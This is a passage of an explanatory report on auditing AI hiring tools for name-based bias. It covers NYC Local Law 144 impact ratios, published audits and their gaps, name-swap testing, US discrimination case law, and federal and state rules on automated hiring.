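An employer who interviews everyone who scores at least 55 selects As at half the rate of Bs. Doubling each B score's distance from the median again would spread the B scores from 26 to 74 and lower the ratio from a half to a third. The published ratio would still be 1.00, because no score would cross the median.

Name effects that run in both directions don't change the scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median, because every group has the same distribution of scores. Even a name effect in one direction has to be large to push the ratio between groups' rates below 0.80, because about half of all applicants score above the median.

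When scores are whole numbers, many applicants can tie at the median. If 30% of applicants score below 7, 40% score exactly 7 and 30% score higher, the median is 7 and only the top 30% count as above it. The auditor is then testing a cutoff of 8, which may be far from the one the employer uses.

### Would a written summary count?

The law covers a tool only if it produces a "simplified output" that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The final rule defines a simplified output as a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. Software that only translates or transcribes text is exempt.

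DCWP's answers to common questions also say that a prediction can be an assessment of a candidate's fit for the job. That fairly describes the evaluative sentence in an AI resume summary, although free text is hardly "simplified" the way a score is. The factual sentences are closer to exempt transcription, but condensing a resume also involves leaving some information out.

How the employer uses the summary may matter more. The tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example in which people choose ten applicants to interview and screening software then removes those who aren't a "good fit". A recruiter who reads only the summary might meet the first condition. One who reads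 the summary and then the resume probably meets none of the conditions, unless the summary gets more weight than any other factor, which would be hard to establish. If a second model turns the summaries into scores and the employer interviews only people above a cutoff, the system is plainly covered.

Even for a covered summariser, it isn't obvious what the auditor would count. The auditor could count the recruiter's interview choices, but those also reflect the recruiter's own judgement. Sorting the summaries into favourable and unfavourable would be no better, because nearly every evaluative sentence that Nghiem and colleagues collected was favourable, so every group would have a rate near 100%.

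Gaebler and colleagues write that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them.

### Checking every cutoff

DCWP first proposed comparing the groups' average scores, then switched to the median in its second draft. In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue that neither measure detects bias reliably. They worked at Holistic AI, a London company that carries out these audits. Their first example is two bell curves with the same average but different spreads, for which both measures always equal 1.

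They propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cutoff instead. If $p$ is the share of all applicants who fail and $R(p)$ is a group's impact ratio at that cutoff, their two measures are

$$\text{AucDI}=\int_0^1 R(p)\,dp$$

and

$$\text{PfDI}=\text{the share of values of }p\text{ for which }R(p)\ge 0.8.$$

AucDI is the average ratio over all cutoffs. PfDI is the chance that a randomly chosen cutoff satisfies the four-fifths rule. Filippi and colleagues tentatively treat 0.80 as the passing mark for both.

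Both measures respond to unequal spread, but they weight all cutoffs equally, including those no employer would use. With the earlier bell curves, whose standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, the impact ratio drops below 0.80 only when fewer than about 19% of all applicants clear the cutoff, so group A's PfDI is about 0.81, just enough to pass. Yet an employer whose cutoff admitted the top 5% of group A would have an impact ratio of 0.59. To account for this, Filippi and colleagues let the auditor weight cutoffs by how likely they are. If the employer's cutoff is known, they recommend calculating the ratio there.

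They also compared the measures on real data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 and used a cutoff of 50. Checking each of the company's ten models for sex and ethnicity gave 20 cases. In three of these, at least one group's ratio was below 0.80 at the company's cutoff but not at the median. In one of the three, the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.80. The differences were larger in the other two, both for applicants of two or more races, with ratios of about 0.75 and 0.78 at the company's cutoff and 0.85 and 0.88 at the median. In a fourth case, a ratio was below 0.80 at the median but not at the company's cutoff.

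The median usually works as a substitute for a company's actual cutoff, at least when that cutoff is near the middle of the scale. It may be less reliable for a company that interviews only its top few percent of applicants. In a January 2023 comment on DCWP's second draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, Holistic AI warned that scores clustered around two separate values could make the measure misleading. DCWP kept the median in the final rule, published that April.

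Neither alternative would help detect name effects that run in both directions, because $R(p)$ is 1 at every cutoff when the groups have the same distribution. Filippi and colleagues assume that an auditor usually has only the tool's outputs, not the resumes or the model. An auditor in that position can't swap the names on resumes and rerun the tool.

### What employers have published

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the audits. The city had no public collection, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024 in 44 reports from 31 organisations.

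| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.80 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date when the employer began using the tool | 86% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |

Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, because the denominator is the highest group's rate. The auditors evidently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

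An audit typically has about 20 ratios that could fall below 0.80, so the 53% is compatible with an earlier search by Wright and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, which found 13 reports in which 96% of the ratios exceeded 0.80. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling short, 56% of audits would contain at least one that did. The ratios within an audit aren't independent, so this calculation is only approximate. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall, and many of the groups defined by race and sex together are small enough for chance to affect their ratios.

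Missing data is the more serious problem. Several audits lacked race or sex for more applicants than they had it for, and an auditor may not fill the gaps by guessing from names. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change the results. If $n$ members of a group applied, $k$ of them passed and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between

$$\frac{k}{n+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+x}{n+x}.$$

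In the city's own example, 170 of 390 Black applicants passed, and the race of another 250 applicants was unknown. The reported ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but it could be anywhere from 0.51, if all 250 were Black and failed, to 1.27, if all 250 were Black and passed.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for audits that employers may present as clean results.

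About 16% of the reports used test data instead of historical data, meaning records of the tool assessing real people. Auditors are supposed to use historical data but may use test data when there are too few records. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will produce ratios near 1 in a large enough sample, whatever the tool does. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

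An auditor using historical data can pool records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the video-interview company HireVue appear to share some results. Pooling makes samples larger, but it can cancel opposite biases. The 108 companies that Kline and colleagues tested had almost no gender gap on average, although some favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pooled such employers could report a ratio near 1 for each of them.

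Some companies still made strong claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that auditor had declared a failure.

### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers publish bias audits. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of nineteen audits in the law's first six months, and Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. That doesn't prove widespread lawbreaking, because an employer can conclude that its tool isn't covered, and an outsider can't check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A clearer sign of trouble is that the law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024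 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they found for 2023.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

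The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, one of the most common auditors, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new data division under a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

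Better enforcement should produce more audits with fewer errors. It won't make audits better at detecting name effects that run in both directions, because even an error-free audit under the current rule compares group totals.

### What an audit would have to add

To detect name effects that run in both directions, an auditor would have to run a name-swap test like the four-arm audit described earlier and publish the flip rate for each arm. The published audit summary should also give the cutoff and the exact version of the model. The version matters because an audit is valid for a year, and a vendor may replace the model several times in that period.

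The city's rule allows auditors to add a name-swap test, since its required calculations are only minimums. Some auditors already do more than the rule requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks on how a company governs the tool and assesses its risks. But a name-swap test couldn't replace the required calculations. Altered resumes would count as test data, and an employer with enough historical data isn't allowed to rely on an audit that uses test data. An employer that did use altered resumes but reported only the required ratios would lose the comparisons between matched resumes that make the test useful.

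Name swaps would also avoid the worst problem in the published audits, because the auditor chooses the names and doesn't need to know any applicant's race or sex. They can be more precise than the impact ratio, too. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Prasanna Tambe and colleagues first applied the impact ratio to language models' ratings of job candidates. They found some disparities, but the ratio was too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so they changed names and pronouns instead.

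The strongest practical objection to testing with altered resumes is that auditors may not get access to the tool. In interviews by Groves and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors said they had serious trouble getting even the data they needed for the existing audits. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm. The law makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit, so a vendor could refuse to process altered resumes. The employer would then have to accept a weaker audit or choose a different product. A future rule could require vendors to accept test applications without making them reveal the model or its code.

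The cost of running the tool is a less convincing objection. With 635 resumes, the four-arm audit takes 5,080 runs. In its comments on the draft rule, NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, reported receiving 368,536 applications in one year, so the audit would add about 1.4% to a year's screening there. NYU Langone objected to the delay caused by having to give applicants ten business days' notice before using a tool, but a name-swap test wouldn't affect that delay. Staff time and the auditor's fee would probably cost more than the runs.

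Auditors also disagree about what to measure. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), written by auditors, recommends comparing an employer's hires with census data on the local population. That might expose a tool that shuts out a whole group, but it still compares only totals. One of the comments collected in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objects that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". The objection is fair, and it also means that equal results don't show a tool is unbiased.

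Auditors in Groves and colleagues' study worried that the current law's vagueness invites cherry-picking, and vendors could game a name-swap requirement too. A vendor could get a low flip rate by testing only resumes that score far above or below the cutoff. Drawing the resumes at random from recent applicants for the job would make this harder, and so would reporting how many scored near the cutoff.

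## What US law accepts as proof of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate-impact claim, an applicant challenges a neutral practice that harms one group disproportionately. In a disparate-treatment claim, the applicant argues that the employer treated someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. A name effect that helps and hurts each group equally almost certainly can't support a disparate-impact claim. It is more likely to support a disparate-treatment claim, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on software that reacts to names.

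### Why disparate impact needs unequal totals

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were not significantly related to doing the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

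Congress wrote the disparate-impact theory into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
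3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A claim based on a balanced name effect fails at step 1. Even if a tenth of all results depend on the name, the groups pass at the same rate, so there is no disparity. The case never reaches step 2, where the employer would have trouble explaining what an applicant's name has to do with the job.

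In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that final promotion totals that favoured Black candidates didn't excuse a discriminatory test. Connecticut gave a written test to employees who wanted to become supervisors. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), for an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the white candidates (14%), and argued that these totals excused the test. The Court reasoned that a Black employee who failed a discriminatory test had still lost an opportunity, and that promoting other Black employees didn't restore it.

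*Teal* therefore gives applicants more protection than the "bottom line" policy in the Uniform Guidelines, which covers only what the federal agencies choose to pursue. If a resume screen has a selection-rate ratio of 0.70 and later interviews even out the totals, a rejected applicant can still sue over the screen.

But the test in *Teal* had unequal pass rates of its own. With two-directional instability, the screen's own ratio is 1.00, and the groups did not fare differently at any earlier step. In dissent, Justice Powell accused the majority of taking language about individuals from disparate-treatment cases and applying it to a disparate-impact case, where the plaintiff's claim rests entirely on what happened to a group. The majority stressed individual rights, but it never suggested that someone could bring a disparate-impact claim without a group disparity.

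*Teal* may be more useful when opposite biases cancel across jobs, for example when a screen favours men for accounting and women for sales. The case concerned successive steps in one promotion process, so applying it to separate jobs would extend the ruling. The extension seems natural because the statute's test is whether a practice is related to "the position in question", and a woman rejected for an accounting job gains nothing from another woman's advantage in sales.

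### The rulings that protect individuals

In disparate-treatment cases, the Court has repeatedly refused to let fairness to a group excuse unfairness to one of its members.

*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) concerned a pension plan that took about 15% more from women's pay than men's. Women live longer on average, so as a group they could expect to collect more, and the higher contributions arguably made the plan fair between the sexes. The Court struck it down because many individual women would not live longer than the average man. It asked whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for that person's sex, which a name swap tests about as directly as an experiment can.

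In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the employer hired fathers of young children for a job but refused to hire mothers of young children. The Supreme Court treated this policy as sex discrimination, even though women were 75% to 80% of the people hired for that job.

The case that deals most directly with harm in both directions is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. Justice Gorsuch imagined an employer that fires a woman, Hannah, for being insufficiently feminine and a man, Bob, for being insufficiently masculine. The employer treats men and women about equally as groups, but Hannah and Bob each lost a job partly because of sex. In the Court's view, the second firing doubles the employer's legal exposure rather than canceling the first.

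The Court also gave a recipe for testing causes, which is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The lower courts required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. So if a summariser causes some people to miss out on an interview because they have Black names and others because they have white names, both groups can sue on equal terms.

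So balance between groups isn't a defence to disparate treatment. But in each of these cases, the employer either had an explicit rule about sex or allegedly acted on a protected trait knowingly. An employer that buys a summariser usually has no such rule and hasn't knowingly acted on a protected trait.

### Did anyone intend it?

Disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive, although a court can sometimes infer one from the difference in treatment. An employer that doesn't know names affect its software's summaries has no motive concerning those names. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because of a lukewarm summary, the summary is the recruiter's honest reason.

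One answer to this objection is that Title VII doesn't require hostility. The pension managers in *Manhart* were following life-expectancy tables, and they still lost. The case shows that a benign reason for treating people differently by sex is no excuse, but the managers knew they were doing so.

The other answer is that the employer has handed part of the decision to the software and should be responsible for what the software does. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in Northern California, partly supports this. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned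 that exempting decisions made by software would gut the discrimination laws, but she dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, open to people aged 40 or older who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been rejected. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Neither ruling decided whether the software was biased. The case may establish who is responsible for a hiring model, but its surviving claims are about group disparities, which a balanced name effect doesn't produce.

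The intent objection is weaker if an audit has shown the employer that its summariser responds to the race a name suggests, and the employer keeps using it without hiding names. The employer could cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Court held that a government does not discriminate intentionally just because it foresees a rule's unequal effects. But *Feeney* concerned a preference for veterans, which was neutral on its face. A tool that scores the same resume differently depending on the applicant's apparent race is harder to call neutral. It resembles a recruiter who favours Black applicants on some days and white applicants on others, and an employer that knowingly kept such a recruiter would have a weak defence.

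Unlike the model, the recruiter has motives, which the law can attribute to the employer. Courts have not settled whether a model's response to a name can be treated the same way. Until they do, an employer that has seen the audit and done nothing is in a much worse position than one that never suspected a problem, which unfortunately gives employers a reason not to check for one.

### Race, or just a different string of letters?

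If the same summary also changes when someone replaces a comma or swaps one typical Black woman's name for another, the employer could argue that its software is erratic rather than discriminatory. Title VII allows employers to make bad or arbitrary decisions as long as they don't make them because of a protected trait.

An employer could hold a lottery among qualified applicants and use the letters of each name to generate the random number. A woman named Keisha who lost might have won as Emily, but she might equally have won as Aaliyah. Changing one thing at a time would show that her name decided the result, but it would be odd to say that her race did. Name-swap experiments change a signal of race rather than race itself, so the *Bostock* test applies to them only if the signal is what matters.

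I​t takes same-group name swaps to find out, and the main experiment on summaries lacks them. They also bear on how much an individual can prove. In a civil case the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If same-group swaps flip results at a rate $f_s$ and other-group swaps flip them at a higher rate $f_o$, the share of the other-group flips that we can attribute to the suggested race or gender is roughly

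$$1-\frac{f_s}{f_o}.$$

If same-group name swaps flip 5% of screening results and other-group swaps flip 9%, race or gender accounts for 44% of the other-group flips. An auditor with enough resumes could be certain that race or gender affects the screen, but any particular flip would more likely be due to the screen's general sensitivity to name changes. The share passes one half only when the other-group rate is more than double the same-group rate. Some courts have used the same arithmetic in toxic drug cases, requiring evidence that a drug at least doubled the risk of an injury before blaming it for one person's injury.

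In the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, Gemma's most affected pair of names had a tail ratio of 1.93, which gives a share of 48%. Even that share is probably too high, because the experiment used re-runs, rather than same-group swaps, as its baseline.

The calculation is crude because it assumes that fragility adds the same number of flips to both kinds of swap, and it treats all resumes alike. The 1991 amendments also help plaintiffs by letting them win if race was a "motivating factor", even when other factors contributed. Plaintiffs therefore have less to prove about how much race mattered, but they must still show that it did, so the harmless-edit objection is serious wherever the auditor hasn't run the control.

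### Proving what another name would have scored

A rejected applicant doesn't see the score, the summary, or the score the same resume would have earned under another name. To get that evidence through the courts, the applicant must first file a complaint with enough facts to make discrimination plausible. Mobley could point to many rejections and how quickly they came. Someone harmed by a balanced name effect has no suspicious pattern to cite, because the employer's totals look fair.

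Testers, who apply for jobs only to check for discrimination, could provide evidence of name effects by sending the same resume under several names. They would need many pairs of resumes, including some pairs with names from the same group, to rule out noise. Published experiments on the same model would add some support. A federal appeals court ruled in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000) that testers can sue under Title VII.

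Once a case reaches the stage where the parties exchange evidence, the applicant is in a good position. Using the employer's own prompt, job posting and cutoff, an expert could run the rejected resume 100 times under names typical of the applicant's group and 100 times under names typical of another group. If the resume passes the cutoff 40 times with the first group's names and 90 times with the second's, that is direct evidence about this applicant's resume, not an inference from an average over other people.

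But the expert needs the same version of the model, which the vendor may have retired by then. An employer that kept only the final decision can't show what the software wrote.

An employer can avoid having to hire the applicant or pay damages by proving that it would have made the same decision even without the discrimination, but a court can still order it to stop the practice. For a resume screen, the employer could show that the resume also fails under other groups' names, or that the applicant lacked a qualification that would have come up later.

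### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On paper, applicants have had these two theories for decades. Since 2025, the federal government has been trying to abandon one of them.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the order also directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact theory creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led both the department and the EEOC to drop the theory.

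The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel went further. Its lawyers accept that the Supreme Court and Congress have made disparate impact part of Title VII, but they argue that the Constitution allows it only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. They propose three limits:

- A practice is lawful if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks, among others, are presumed to qualify.
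- The applicant has to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity.
- The applicant has to identify an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer just as well.

These limits would defeat many traditional claims, but a claim based on a name effect in one direction might survive. Name swaps isolate the cause because the resumes are otherwise identical. Hiding the name is an inexpensive alternative that deprives the model of nothing relevant, and the opinion itself presumes that blind auditions are job-related. The employer would defend the summariser as a whole as a useful tool, and might win under the first limit. Still, a preference for certain names is close to the "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier that even these lawyers consider unlawful.

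None of this helps with a balanced name effect, because there is no disparity for the limits to apply to. But the opinion's central principle, that Title VII promises equal treatment and not equal outcomes, fits such an effect fairly well, because a screen that flips results in both directions treats applicants unequally even though the outcomes are equal.

### What remains of the Guidelines

The opinion isn't a court ruling. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. The opinion also doesn't cover the federal age discrimination law, so it doesn't apply to the age claim against Workday.

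The proposal that the EEOC sent to the White House in October appears to be its planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines. Law360 describes it as covering "decades-old guidelines" on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, which fits the 1978 Guidelines but not the 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. On October 28, the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the 2012 guidance (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

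The law firm Ogletree Deakins cautions that the EEOC's November target for a final rule is aspirational and that the Guidelines stay in place until the agency publishes the rule and it takes effect. Other agencies have their own copies. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, announced that it has already deleted its references to the Guidelines through an interim rule. The Labor Department's version was still in the federal code in mid-June, according to eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*.

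The Guidelines also require employers to keep the records needed to calculate an impact ratio. DirectEmployers (2026) reported in June that the White House had extended approval for these recordkeeping requirements until June 2029. The EEOC plans to repeal them too, but it has to invite public comment first.

Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the EEOC's four-fifths rule but would not change Title VII, which has never mentioned the rule. The EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it issue binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting, so the Guidelines were always advice that courts could follow or ignore. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. Ogletree Deakins points out that employers would mainly lose an accepted method of proving that a test is job-related, and that courts may continue to use that method.

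### The argument over group totals

Critics of disparate impact have a point that it can push employers to make decisions based on race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost the suit. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers face constant pressure to adjust their results by race. It also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

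A developer who fixes a biased screen's impact ratio by adding flips in the other direction does something similar, because the screen then treats more people according to race. Hiding names is a better remedy by the critics' standards, because it applies to everyone in the same way. When the name effects are balanced, hiding names also can't be an attempt to change the racial balance.

Supporters reply that without the theory, an employer could keep a useless requirement that shuts out a whole group if nobody could prove a discriminatory motive. That was roughly the situation in *Griggs*. They also defend the Guidelines as a check on quality. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2025) argues that without them, "merit" could mean whatever an individual manager wants, and cites research that well-designed, validated hiring procedures can raise productivity by 20%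 to 50%. That figure supports validating tests rather than any particular regulation. Employers could still validate tests voluntarily, though fewer probably would. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have also called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers who rely on it.

The opinion's weakest legal argument concerns business necessity. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court said that a practice had to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way". Congress thought that ruling too lenient and stated in the 1991 act that it was restoring the earlier meaning of business necessity. The opinion's standard, which anything convenient or helpful would meet, looks weaker than the one Congress rejected. But the Court warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional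 questions, and in 2026 it narrowed a similar provision of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intent. The Court may therefore end up agreeing with the opinion, even if the opinion is a strained reading of the statute.

### Can intent matter if the group isn't worse off?

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which raises a question similar to the one about balanced harm. Parents in Maryland say that a school district designed its admissions policy for four selective middle schools to reduce the number of Asian American students. Students qualify for a lottery through standardised test scores, but those from wealthier schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026)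 reports that the lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were still admitted at higher rates than their share of applicants would predict.

The justices will decide whether such plaintiffs must show that their group "suffered an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool" (quoted in Somin, 2026, *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*). The lower courts in effect required a comparison of group totals to prove intent. The parents argue that under that approach a government could set racial targets, meet them and escape any inquiry into its motives. The district calls its policy "a colorblind lottery". Somin, a law professor whose wife represented the plaintiffs in a similar earlier case, thinks the lower courts' approach would permit a great deal of deliberate discrimination.

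A ruling for the parents would strengthen the principle that unfair treatment isn't excused by overall results that look fair. It wouldn't make a name-sensitive summariser unlawful, because the parents allege a racial purpose and the typical employer has none. A ruling for the district wouldn't necessarily change how courts read Title VII's protection of "any individual", because the case arises under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds public bodies.

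### State rules for AI hiring

As federal agencies withdraw, state law matters more, and several states have written rules with hiring software in mind.

In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. The rules keep disparate-impact claims available under state law regardless of what the federal government does, but an applicant still has to start by showing a difference between groups.

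California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They prohibit discrimination through a proxy, which is a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait. A name could easily qualify. The regulations also make an employer's testing for bias relevant when someone sues, which partly offsets the incentive not to test. The requirement to keep data from these systems for four years may be the most useful provision for an applicant trying to reconstruct a score.

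Colorado's 2024 act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours "an individual or group of individuals". The mention of individuals seems to allow claims about balanced harm, but because the treatment or impact must be "unlawful", the answer depends on other discrimination laws. The act also required yearly impact assessments and a chance to appeal to a human. In 2025 legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026, so that they had another session to revise it, and the 2024 text may not be the one that applies to employers.

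Illinois law has the most promising wording for someone harmed by a balanced effect. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in hiring if it "has the effect of" subjecting people to discrimination based on protected traits. Applicants therefore don't have to prove intent, which is the largest obstacle under federal law. Courts could read the phrase as ordinary disparate impact, and then equal overall pass rates across groups would protect the employer. But the provision doesn't expressly require a group disparity, so an applicant whose resume reliably passes only under another group's names could argue that the software had the effect of discriminating against them individually.
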